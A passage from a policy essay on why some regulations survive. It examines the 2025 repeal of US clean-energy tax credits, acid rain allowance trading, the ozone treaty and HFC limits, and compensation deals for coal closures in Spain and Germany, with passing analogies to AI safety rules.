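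The credits that survived are only weak evidence that subsidies create defenders, because most of the industries they support had Republican support before 2022. Biofuels are the clearest case. *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans* (Brugger 2025) quotes Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, who said in March 2025 that some Midwestern members "absolutely have red lines" on farm-based energy but did not announce them in public. The same members had pushed for ethanol credits in 2023. Batteries are better evidence, because the act had paid for a wave of new battery factories, many of them in the South, and Republican senators protected the credit for energy storage.

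### How the defenders voted

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chairman of the tax-writing committee to ask that any changes to the credits be "targeted and pragmatic". One of them was Buddy Carter, whose Georgia district has a $7.6 billion Hyundai car and battery plant. Asked how far he would go to defend the credits, Carter told Brugger, "For me, it's not a red line." In May, 38 other House Republicans demanded full repeal and complained that "parochial interests" were undermining the president.

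Four House members who wanted repeal blocked the bill in the budget committee on a Friday night, then let it through that Sunday after negotiating deeper cuts, Utility Dive reported. The credits' defenders never carried out a similar threat. Fourteen of them had restated their support that week, but the House then passed a harsher version by 215 votes to 214, so one changed vote would have defeated it. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, 13 of the 14 voted yes, and the other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to vote yes.

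Four Republican senators had also written in defence of the credits, and Axios (2025) noted at the time that four were enough to defeat the bill. Only one of them, Thom Tillis, voted against it on 1 July, and his main objection was to cuts in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That morning the Senate also rejected a Democratic amendment about the clean-energy credits by 51 votes to 49, with only two Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, in favour (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

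Murkowski won some concessions by holding out. Senate leaders dropped a new tax on wind and solar projects, apparently to secure her vote, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Strip Out Their Unpopular Last-Minute Energy Tax*. They also gave developers a year to start construction, up from 60 days in the House bill. The extra time could allow a project that was nearly ready to get the whole credit, but it did little for the industry's longer-term prospects. E&E News' *What’s next for IRA tax credits?* reports that the House's chief tax writer called the Senate's energy text "virtually the House bill".

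The House passed the final version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. All 21 signers of the March letter voted for it, according to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025), an opinion piece highly critical of them. If any two of them had voted no, the bill would have failed. The only Republicans who voted no were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Massie had signed the letter demanding full repeal. Fitzpatrick was one of the 32 possible opponents whom Mihan and Fankhauser had named, but their figures show no clean-energy investment in his district.

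The same figures provide little evidence that investment won Republican support for the credits. Of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment, two signed the March letter and four signed the letter for full repeal. Eleven of the 25 were from Texas, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that every House Republican from the state voted for the bill. Almost all of the 25 held safe seats, while many of the credits' defenders held competitive ones. Members seem to have defended the credits more because they feared losing an election than because their districts had received a lot of investment.

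The credits' defenders had other reasons to vote for the bill. Without it, income taxes would have risen for most Americans at the end of the year. The Hill's *House moderates accept sledgehammer approach to green energy tax credits* reports that Mike Lawler of New York called a larger deduction for state and local taxes his "number one focus in Washington", and the bill provided one. A member who cared about the credits could reasonably have cared more about these other tax provisions.

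### Who got the credit for the factories

For the theory to hold among voters, people had to notice new projects and thank the politicians responsible. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested both steps in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. They surveyed 5,026 American adults online in 2024 and measured how far each lived from the nearest new wind farm, solar farm or clean-energy factory. They compared people within the same state and adjusted for local conditions such as income and past voting.

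The fifth of people who lived nearest to a clean-energy project were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have noticed one than the fifth who lived farthest away. They were no more likely to hold President Biden responsible for it, though the study could not rule out an effect smaller than about seven points. Across the country, 41 percent of people thought Biden was largely responsible for clean-energy investment in their state, eight points fewer than said the same of their governor. The question's wording, "your state", may have favoured governors.

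The researchers also collected public statements about 327 factory projects. Governors commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials, perhaps because a factory has to operate under several governments of both parties. Even the administration mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which passed with votes from both parties, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act.

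Gazmararian told Heatmap that he visited Weirton, West Virginia, where a battery plant was being built on the site of an old steel mill. When he asked a local politician who was responsible for the plant, the politician laughed and named Baby Dog, the governor's pet, which had its own seat at ribbon-cuttings. The governor did have a fair claim to credit, since the state had offered the company its own incentives.

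In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared voters in counties that had received clean-energy factories under Biden with voters in similar counties that had not. They found no gain for the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, in the 2024 presidential election.

The researchers then interviewed people around two battery plants that Ford was building, one in Marshall, Michigan, and one with a Korean partner in Glendale, Kentucky. Ford expected the Michigan plant to employ 1,700 people, or one for every 78 residents of its county, and the Kentucky plant 5,000, or one for every 22. Almost all the interviewees welcomed the jobs, but most local leaders credited their state governments and thought the plants would go ahead without federal help. "What we've got, the money we need, it's in place," they told the researchers.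 In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

The Michigan plant did influence one election. In August 2024, three candidates for the Marshall Township board campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant, and all three won easily. Opponents, who worried about the plant's appearance and environmental effects, already lived in the township. The company had not yet hired most of its workers for the plant, and many would have to come from elsewhere. There was no similar campaign in Glendale, which has no elected local government to campaign against.

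A third study, Pike's *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment* (2025), also found no general gain for Democrats, but estimated that investment moved votes towards them by two to three points in counties exposed to both foreign competition and the cost of cutting emissions. New factories may win votes where people have lost factories before, and local newspapers in these counties described the new plants as a revival of manufacturing. An effect found in only some groups can be due to chance, but Pike had a prior reason to expect this one and found a similar pattern in a separate survey of voters.

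### A vote that local factories did change

Members of Congress do sometimes break with their party for a local industry. In 2023 the House voted on whether to overturn Biden's suspension of new tariffs on solar panels from Southeast Asia. American panel makers wanted the tariffs because they compete with imports, while many developers and installers opposed them because they buy imports. Nathan Mariano analysed the vote for a Washington think tank in CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*

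Most members followed their party, but 12 of 206 Democrats voted for the tariffs and 8 of 217 Republicans voted against them. Each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its representative would support the tariffs, and this largely explained which Democrats defected. The number of solar developers in a district made no measurable difference. The estimate is based on very few Democratic defectors, though several of them also gave solar manufacturing as their reason.

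Defecting was much easier than it would be in 2025. The tariff vote stood alone, so members could protect a factory without voting down their party's whole agenda. The solar industry was divided and fossil-fuel companies had no clear side, so members could present their vote as one about China or jobs. Biden had also promised to veto the resolution, and did, so the Democrats who defected did him little harm. If an AI safety rule creates business for auditors, their support would probably help the rule more in a separate vote on audits than in a budget bill.

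### Why the beneficiaries did not save the law

The act was harder to defend because voters did not connect the factories with it, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because companies knew where the money came from. In one week of March 2025, 22 electric-vehicle and battery firms met staff from nearly four dozen congressional offices. Gazmararian argues that lobbying and public opinion depend on each other, because a member of Congress has less reason to defy party leaders for a company if voters will not notice how the vote hurt them.

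Carmakers seem to have worked harder to defend the credit that pays them to make batteries than the one that helped customers buy electric cars, Gazmararian told Heatmap, even though battery factories need those customers. Bergquist and Shepherd likewise found that local leaders supported public money for "this project" but not for clean energy in general. Leaders of the building trades unions understood the federal government's role well, but one struggled to persuade his members that Trump would undo policies that helped them.

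Congress made such a narrow defence easier by sparing projects already under way. A developer that had started building before 2025 kept its credit, and one that was nearly ready had a year to start. Projects not yet planned in detail lost the most, and they had no owners or workers to lobby for them. Sparing existing projects was probably fair to investors who had relied on the old law, but it also led some of the law's best-funded defenders to stop fighting repeal.

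Party loyalty was the largest obstacle to keeping the subsidies. Trump had campaigned against the act and wanted the bill passed by 4 July. A Republican who blocked it would have faced his anger and perhaps a primary challenger. Democrats had passed the act alone, so no Republican had an earlier vote for it to defend.

Supporters of repeal also had a serious argument about cost. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated that the clean-energy subsidies would cost about $369 billion over ten years, but in their letter, the 38 House Republicans cited a January 2025 estimate of $825 billion from the same office. Most of the credits had no cap, so their cost rose as more people used them. Some of the money also went to projects that would have happened anyway. Ford and its partner announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the act existed. However, the think tank Energy Innovation estimated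 that the House's version of the bill would lead to 830,000 lost jobs by 2030 and raise consumers' energy bills.

### Whether the law had too little time

Defenders of the theory can reply that Congress repealed the credits too soon to test it fairly. In 2012, Germany's states held up a cut to solar payments and won modest concessions before it became law. By then, German wind and solar firms had received guaranteed prices for more than a decade. The American act was less than three years old when Congress repealed the credits. Canary Media's *Michigan bets on EVs to revive its economy* reported that many of the largest factories planned for the state had not broken ground in autumn 2024. Turner (2024), who tracks clean-energy factories, cites a *Financial Times* count in which 40 percent of more than 100 large projects were behind schedule.

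More time would probably not have won over many voters. Gazmararian and colleagues looked separately at factories already in operation and found that people living nearby were still no more likely to credit Biden. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* covered a longer period, following households in Germany, Switzerland and Britain for several years, and found that living with solar panels did not change people's party loyalties or trust in government. The study did not measure support for solar subsidies, which could still have changed.

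The reply is more convincing for companies. A firm with a working factory and a thousand employees has more to lose than one with only a plot of land, and its workers can vote and attend meetings. A few more years would have produced many more such firms. But the credits would also have cost more, so the next government that wanted to cut taxes would have been more tempted to repeal them for the savings.

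The act avoided a voter revolt like the one that ended Canada's fuel charge, apparently because it hid its costs. No mass movement rose against it, as Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* points out, and few people think the credits lost Democrats the 2024 election. Congress repealed the credits anyway. By June 2026 Democrats had introduced a bill to restore the renewable-energy credits, and Fitzpatrick had introduced an energy tax credit bill with the building trades, according to a letter from SEEC (2026), a group of House Democrats.

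## Acid rain and ozone: rules that regulated firms could live with or profit from

The clean-energy credits paid companies, yet they stayed fully in force for less than three years. Two older rules put strict limits on companies and have held up much better. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, led the chemical industry to stop making substances that destroy the ozone layer. A 1990 American law used a market in permits to cut the pollution that causes acid rain. The market later collapsed, but the pollution did not come back. Under both rules, many regulated firms limited their losses or even made money.

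### How the sulphur dioxide market worked

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which forms acid in the air and can fall as acid rain hundreds of miles away. In the United States, much of the gas came from old power stations in the Midwest and Appalachia, while the damage worried north-eastern states and Canada. Earlier laws had set strict federal limits only for new power stations, which gave utilities a reason to keep their old ones running. By 1985, units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new ones produced 83 percent of the industry's sulphur dioxide, according to *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998). Schmalensee helped to prepare the government's proposals for the programme they studied, and Joskow advised on its regulations.

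The 1990 law capped power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions at about 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a fixed number of permits, called allowances, and gave nearly all of them to utilities free. Each allowance let its holder emit one ton in that year or later. Monitors measured each generating unit's emissions, and after the year ended the unit's owner had to surrender an allowance for every ton. Owners who fell short paid a fine of $2,000 a ton and had to make extra cuts later. Owners with spare allowances could sell or save them.

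Congress brought in the limits in two phases. They applied to the 263 dirtiest units from 1995 to 1999, then expanded in 2000 to cover about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the country. The number of allowances a unit received depended mainly on how much fuel it had burned from 1985 to 1987. The basic formula for the first phase allowed 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. A unit that had burned fuel containing 20 trillion Btu a year could therefore emit 50 million pounds, or 25,000 tons, so it got 25,000 allowances. In the second phase the rate fell to at most 1.2 pounds, which gave the same unit about 12,000 allowances.

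Suppose two such units each emit 35,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year in the first phase and hold 25,000 allowances. Unit A can cut its emissions for $100 a ton by switching to low-sulphur coal. Unit B would have to install a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust, for $500 a ton. Allowances sell for $300 each.

| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | Cuts 10,000 tons for $1 million | Cuts 20,000 tons for $2 million, sells 10,000 allowances for $3 million |
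| Unit B | Cuts 10,000 tons for $5 million | Cuts nothing, buys 10,000 allowances for $3 million |
| Total cost of cutting emissions | $6 million | $2 million |
| Total emissions | 50,000 tons | 50,000 tons |

Trading turns A's cost of $1 million into a profit of $1 million and saves B $2 million, while total emissions stay the same.

### Who got the allowances

Joskow and Schmalensee report that people expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year once the programme was fully running. The government could have auctioned them and used the money to cut taxes. But Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that utilities and their customers' representatives would have fought an auction, and that legislators valued having something to hand out. Giving the allowances away did not loosen the cap, and utilities still gained from each ton they cut,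 as firms with free permits did in Australia.

During the 1980s three powerful opponents blocked any acid rain law. President Reagan disliked environmental regulation. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the main House committee, feared tighter limits on car exhaust. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was protecting his state's high-sulphur coal. By 1989 George H. W. Bush had won the presidency on a promise to protect the environment, and a senator from Maine who wanted acid rain controls had replaced Byrd as leader. Once a law looked likely, legislators competed for allowances.

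The second phase of the acid rain programme alone had about 30 rules for sharing out emission allowances. One applied only to states with very large generating capacity whose population had grown by more than a quarter in eight years, and only Florida qualified. Another fitted a utility in Springfield, Missouri, with fewer than 78,000 customers. The senator who chaired the environment committee won extra allowances for power stations in his state, North Dakota. To protect the cap, the negotiators added a clause that scaled nearly all allocations down to a fixed total, which cut them by almost 10 percent. Favours to one utility therefore mostly reduced other utilities' allowances rather than adding to pollution.

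The dirtiest states faced the largest costs, but the allocation of allowances did not consistently favour them. In the first phase, Ohio, Indiana and Illinois got 6 to 7 percent more than the basic formula implied. For the second phase, Joskow and Schmalensee compared each state's allowances with the average from three plausible alternative formulas. West Virginia got 18 percent less than that average, Pennsylvania 14 percent less and Kentucky 8 percent less. California, which had little sulphur dioxide to cut, got three times that average.

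Congress never voted on the allocation separately, so the two economists simulated votes by assuming that legislators would back whichever formula gave their state more allowances. A formula that was harder on dirty states beat one that cut every state's emissions by the same percentage, 70 to 24 in the Senate and 303 to 126 in the House, because there were more clean states than dirty ones. The free allowances helped hold a majority together, but they did not fully compensate the biggest losers. The coal states may also have cared more about mining jobs and given up allowances to protect them.

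### What miners were offered

Byrd proposed generous payments for high-sulphur coal miners who lost their jobs because of the law. Bush threatened to veto any bill that included them, and the Senate rejected the proposal by one vote. Congress instead authorised $250 million in unemployment benefits and training for workers in any industry who were displaced by the law. By May 1995 the government had spent less than $29 million of it.

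Miners got more indirect help. Congress set aside 3.5 million allowances, worth about $700 million at the expected price of $200 each, for utilities that installed scrubbers, which let them keep burning high-sulphur coal. Most utilities still found it cheaper to switch fuels. Schmalensee and Stavins report that 52 percent of the units in the first phase mainly switched to low-sulphur coal or blended it in, and about 10 percent installed scrubbers. Miners were also losing political influence. Employment in eastern coal mines had already fallen from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990, largely because of higher productivity.

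### Lower emissions and a market that collapsed

The programme worked better than its designers expected. Between 1990 and 2004, power-station emissions fell from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, even though coal stations generated 25 percent more electricity. By 2010 they were down to 5.1 million. Nearly every utility complied. Schmalensee and Stavins put the annual cost at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, and the annual benefits at between $59 billion and $116 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefits came from people living longer because they breathed in fewer fine particles, an effect Congress had barely considered.

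Trading was only one reason the cuts cost so little. Railway deregulation around 1980 had made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest, which accounts for about a third of the early cuts in emissions. Estimates of how much trading saved compared with more prescriptive rules range from 15 to 90 percent.

The evidence on fine particles justified a much lower cap, but the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to lower it. In 2005 the agency tried to do so through a separate rule that required utilities in many eastern states to surrender extra allowances for each ton. Allowance prices rose from below $300 in early 2004 to above $1,200. North Carolina, other states and some utilities sued. In July 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the rule because the Clean Air Act makes each state responsible for pollution that harms its neighbours, and unlimited trading between states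 could not guarantee that each state would cut that pollution. Allowance prices fell from $315 to $115 that day.

The EPA's replacement limited trading between states, so utilities could no longer meet their obligations by buying the old national allowances, which sold for 56 cents each at the agency's 2012 auction. Emissions continued to fall, to about a million tons in 2019, as cheap natural gas displaced coal and a separate rule on mercury pushed utilities to install scrubbers or close old units. In February 2026 the EPA repealed an update to the mercury rule, and opponents of the repeal have asked the agency to reconsider in their *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration*.

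Some parts of the acid rain programme lasted longer than others. The national cap is still law, but it is so far above actual emissions that it constrains nobody. The market had a real effect for about fifteen years. Pollution has stayed down since then because of stricter rules and cheaper fuels. This ending was very different from that of the Australian carbon price, since the court was responding partly to states that wanted more protection from their neighbours' pollution.

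Utilities that had cut emissions early and saved their allowances still fared badly. Congress had specified in the law that allowances were not property, so their owners had no right to compensation. Some utilities had joined the lawsuits rather than defend the market. A firm that accepts valuable rights in return for tolerating a rule relies on later governments to keep those rights valuable.

### Why chemical companies accepted the ozone treaty

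Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard coolants in refrigerators and the gas in many spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the case for controls. In 1980 CFC producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further regulation.

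DuPont had begun looking for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. The replacements would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 the Alliance and DuPont announced that they would support international limits. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had made some regulation likely, and American producers feared that Congress would restrict them while their European competitors carried on, whereas a treaty would bind everyone.

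Regulating CFCs would also create a market for substitutes. CFCs were an old product that many companies could make, but the substitutes required research and new factories, which favoured large firms such as DuPont and Britain's ICI. Historians disagree about how far this drove DuPont's decision. CFCs earned only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could afford to lose them. It also did not promise to stop making them until March 1988, after a panel of scientists had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. DuPont had earlier shelved its research on substitutes, which suggests that regulation led to the substitutes more than the other way round.

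Poorer countries had little reason to join the treaty. They had caused little of the damage, and many were just starting to make refrigerators in large numbers. The treaty gave them an extra ten years to meet its limits, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. China and India still refused to join until 1990, when richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects such as converting refrigerator factories. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

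The treaty's limits were also easy to tighten. The 1987 version required richer countries only to halve CFC production over about a decade. Expert panels, which include people from industry, review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. By a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, governments can then speed up the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every member after six months, without ratification by national parliaments. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

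Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and two years later moved the date to 1996. The American sulphur dioxide law had no similar procedure for tightening its cap, so the EPA had to look for other legal powers and ended up wrecking the market. Countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that the ozone treaty originally targeted, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. In one violation, factories in eastern China secretly made a banned CFC in the 2010s, until monitoring stations detected it and the Chinese government closed the factories.

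### Hydrofluorocarbons in the United States

Many of the products that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are greenhouse gases hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over the next three decades. Chemical companies had again developed replacements, and this time many of the companies wanted the limits.

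In 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act with support from both parties, and President Trump signed it. The law cuts the production and use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. It works much like the sulphur dioxide market, with a falling cap and tradable allowances that the EPA gives mostly to existing producers and importers. Makers of alternative coolants operate in many states, which helps explain the bipartisan support, according to *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026).

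A separate EPA rule from 2023 limited the coolants that companies could use in new equipment. New supermarket systems had been due to use coolants with no more than 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, depending on the system. In May 2026 the Trump administration loosened the rule. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) raises the limit to 1,400 times until 2032, and EPA claims that the whole package will save $976 million by 2050. Grocers had the most to gain because they buy the equipment, and the older kind is cheaper.

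Manufacturers objected to the delay because they had already paid for the transition. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that use carbon dioxide as the coolant, told the EPA that it had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original deadlines. John Hurst, who runs the manufacturers' main alliance, told Chemnick that the delay meant "rewarding the companies that did not invest", including foreign firms that still sell older models. CFC producers and users founded his organisation, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, in 1980 to fight limits on those chemicals.

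The alliance and four other industry groups sued in June, and NRDC, an environmental organisation, sued on the same side in July. So did 18 states, all Democratic-led, according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). The distributors' and contractors' groups make an economic argument as well as a legal one. The 2020 law is still shrinking the supply of HFCs while the new rule increases demand for them. PHCC (2026), which represents plumbing and cooling contractors, cites the EPA's own projection that this will raise refrigerant prices by 12 to 24 percent by 2029.

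But industry is divided. The Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* shows that four trade associations whose members rely on refrigeration have asked to join the case to defend the new rule. McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reported in November that Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not go far enough. Even the groups that oppose the delay welcomed one part of the package, permission to install air conditioners made before 2025, which would otherwise have sat unsold in warehouses.

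The overall cap has held up better than the equipment rule. A refrigerant company asked the Supreme Court to strike down the system for allocating allowances, arguing that Congress had given the EPA no guidance on how to allocate them. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2026) urged the court not to take the case. The Trump administration was therefore defending the cap in the same month that it loosened the equipment rule. Two of the trade groups now suing over the equipment rule also supported the EPA, according to Contracting Business' *Supreme Court Lets EPA AIM Act Refrigerant Allocation Rule Stand*. The court declined to hear the case in June.

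### Three reasons for firms to accept a rule

A firm that holds valuable rights has a stake in the system that created them. Utilities with spare sulphur dioxide allowances gained from a tight cap, which raised the price of allowances, while utilities that had to buy them gained from a loose cap. Giving firms free rights is therefore more likely to divide an industry than to win its support. Even firms that receive them may prefer no rule, as in Australia.

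A firm that sells the replacement has a stronger motive to defend the rule, because it earns more the longer the rule lasts and the stricter it becomes. It may even lobby to tighten the rule, as makers of new coolants did with the limits on HFCs. But the replacement's buyers may object to its price. Households hardly noticed the price of the coolant in a refrigerator, but supermarket chains have to buy whole refrigeration systems and have their own lobbyists. An AI company that already tests its models may favour safety rules for a related reason, since it loses little if its competitors have to do the same.

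A utility that has paid for a scrubber cannot get the money back through repeal, so it has less reason to seek one. But it may not want to keep the rule either, because scrubbers are expensive to run. Some American power stations switched off their equipment for removing nitrogen oxides, another pollutant, when permits to emit them became cheap. A refrigerator factory that has converted from CFCs is much less likely to go back, since its suppliers and customers have changed too. Timing also matters. In the HFC dispute, the EPA loosened the supermarket limits just before they took effect, when manufacturers had already invested but most grocers had not.

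### The objection that free rights reward polluters

Under the basic formulas for sulphur dioxide, utilities that had burned the most coal received the most allowances, while a company that had invested early in cleaner power received fewer. Two Wisconsin units that had closed in 1988 also received allowances. The only benefit to people who had breathed the pollution was cleaner air. Giving allowances away can also encourage firms to pollute more in the hope of a larger share next time, but Congress avoided this for sulphur dioxide by basing allowances on fuel records from before the law.

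The usual defence of giving utilities free allowances is that state regulators set most electricity prices in 1990, so utilities would have to pass the value of the allowances on to customers. The objection that free allowances enrich companies is much stronger where the market sets prices. When the European Union began its carbon market in 2005, power companies got most of their permits free, raised their prices as if they had paid for them, and made billions of euros. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits.

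Paying firms to stop polluting can go wrong in the same way. Under a separate climate treaty, factories in China and India sold carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, and some factories appear to have produced extra waste gas so that they could be paid to destroy it.

Governments can limit the windfall that firms get from a rule without losing the support it creates. In the late 1980s, the United States gave CFC producers free tradable rights to make CFCs, based on their 1986 output. As the limits tightened, the remaining CFCs became scarce and more profitable, so Congress taxed them from 1990, which took back much of the gain and made substitutes more competitive.

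## Coal closures in Spain and Germany: paying workers and regions

Some coal miners lost their jobs because of the American acid rain law and got little help. Spain and Germany, which set out to close whole coal industries, negotiated with miners' unions before paying both the workers and their regions. Spain's deal was cheap and seems to have won votes for the government that made it. Germany's cost far more, and a party that opposes the coal exit has kept gaining support in the eastern coalfields.

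### What Spain offered its miners

By 2018 Spanish coal mining had been shrinking for three decades and depended on state aid. European Union rules required Spain to end that aid for uncompetitive mines by the end of the year. Workers, unions, town councils and local businesses had delayed earlier closure plans for decades, according to WRI's *Spain's National Strategy to Transition Coal-Dependent Communities*. In June 2018 a Socialist government under Pedro Sánchez took office and made climate policy a priority. Its ecological transition minister, Teresa Ribera, negotiated for six weeks with the unions and the mining companies. On 24 October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. About 1,677 miners and contractors' workers would lose their jobs, and the government promised €250 million in support by 2027.

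BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 25/2018* (2018), the decree that put the deal into law, sets out the terms for workers. Miners could retire early at 48 on 72 percent of their recent gross pay. Years spent in the hardest mining jobs counted as extra age, so some could retire younger. Miners with 25 years of contributions also qualified, and those with 20 to 24 years got slightly less. Younger miners could leave with €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked. A miner who earned €100 a day and had worked for ten years would get €45,000.

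These payments went to the mining companies' own staff. Contractors' workers could join a job pool, which offered retraining and priority for jobs restoring old mines. The rest of the money was for the mining districts, to attract new businesses, improve public facilities and clean up the land. Union and company negotiators later told researchers that they would not have accepted the deal without the payments to workers, and that the plans for local industry were also key.

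### How the coal towns voted

Spain held a general election in April 2019, six months after the deal. In a 2024 study, Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino used the election to test how coal towns had reacted. They compared 108 municipalities that contained or were close to a closing mine with 416 others in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel, using results from five general elections between 2008 and 2019. Campos and colleagues cite the study as evidence that credible compensation can turn opponents into supporters.

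Coal towns already leaned towards the Socialists, so the researchers compared changes in the party's vote share rather than the shares themselves, a method called difference-in-differences. The Socialist share rose 1.8 points more in coal municipalities than in the others, and this difference is the estimated effect.

The method assumes that, without the deal, the Socialist vote would have changed in parallel in the two groups. It had done so in the four earlier elections, which makes the assumption more believable. The result also held when the researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the coal municipalities, and when they compared those municipalities with the whole of Spain. The Socialists' gain shrank slightly with distance from the closing mines.

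The 1.8-point gain is small, but governments usually lose votes where local jobs disappear. Payments to miners do not seem to explain the gain, because it was no larger in municipalities where more miners lived. It was larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, compared with about 20 percent in León and Teruel. Unions in Asturias had held meetings to explain the deal, and coal union representatives endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. However, Asturias differs from the other two provinces in many ways, so this only suggests that unions mattered.

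The study also could not rule out other changes in coal towns at the same time, such as heavier campaigning. Voters were judging a promise, because the government had not yet spent most of the money. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the industry was small and failing, the end of state aid left its unions with little bargaining power, and the Socialists had close ties to those unions. A government that tried to close a large and profitable industry would have a much harder time.

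### What the Spanish districts received

The government spent much more than it had promised. *La vicepresidenta Ribera informa de los planes del Gobierno sobre transición justa* (2023), a statement from Ribera's ministry, MITECO, puts aid to the mining districts at more than €750 million by the end of 2023. Some of the later money came from European Union funds.

The results are harder to judge, since most of the figures come from the government. MITECO's *Finaliza con éxito el programa de apoyo al empleo a los excedentes* (2024) reports that 95 percent of active participants in the job programme had found work, a figure that excludes anyone who dropped out or never took part. The ministry had also supported 374 business projects since 2019. Their owners had pledged to create 1,975 jobs but may not have created them all.

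Grants to businesses were expected to create far more jobs per euro than restoring mined land. Figures from ISTAS (2022), a trade-union research institute, imply a cost of about €26,000 per expected job for the grants and about €372,000 for restoration. But restoration has other benefits, and it suited former miners, who could start at once and already knew the sites.

Actúa, a small party, called the agreement insufficient for the mining districts and said the government had imposed it on the unions, according to El Mirón de Soria's *Actúa, contra la "descarbonización exprés" del Gobierno*. But industriAll Europe, the European federation of industrial unions, still presented it as a model seven years later in its *Just Transition Agreement* (2025).

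The mine closures probably would have lasted without the compensation, because the mines could not make money once state aid ended. The deal made the closures quick and avoided the resistance that had delayed earlier plans. Coal's share of Spanish electricity dropped from 14.3 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. The mine closures explain only part of that drop, because Spain's coal power stations had burned mostly imported coal and a rising European carbon price made them expensive to run.

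### Germany's coal commission

Germany had a much larger industry to close. Coal supplied more than a third of its electricity in 2018, and about 20,000 people worked in lignite, a soft brown coal that companies dig from open pits and burn nearby. That June, the government set up a commission with members from industry, unions, environmental groups, research institutes and the coal regions. In January 2019, 27 of its 28 voting members backed a plan to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. The lone opponent represented residents of Lusatia, an eastern coal region, and wanted a faster exit to save villages from the mines.

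Parliament passed two laws in July 2020 that set the closing date and shared out the money.

| Who receives it | What the laws provide |
|---|---|
| Coal regions | Up to €40 billion by 2038 for railways, research centres, public buildings and other projects |
| Lignite companies | €4.35 billion, of which €2.6 billion is for RWE in the west and €1.75 billion for LEAG in the east |
| Owners of hard-coal power stations | Payments set by auction, in which the owners who ask for the least close first |
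| Workers aged 58 or over | Monthly payments for up to five years until they can draw a pension, at a total cost of up to about €4.8 billion |

The auctions limited what owners of hard-coal plants could demand, because an owner who held out for more risked losing to a lower bid. Owners were also told that any plant still running in the 2030s could be closed without payment. The first auction closed 11 plants for about €317 million in total. One of them, Moorburg in Hamburg, had opened only five years earlier.

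Lignite had no such competition, and the government had to bargain with two companies. Critics argued that the rising carbon price would have made many of the companies' plants unprofitable before the closing dates, so taxpayers were buying out a business with little future. The European Commission also questioned whether the payments were larger than necessary, and did not approve RWE's share until December 2023.

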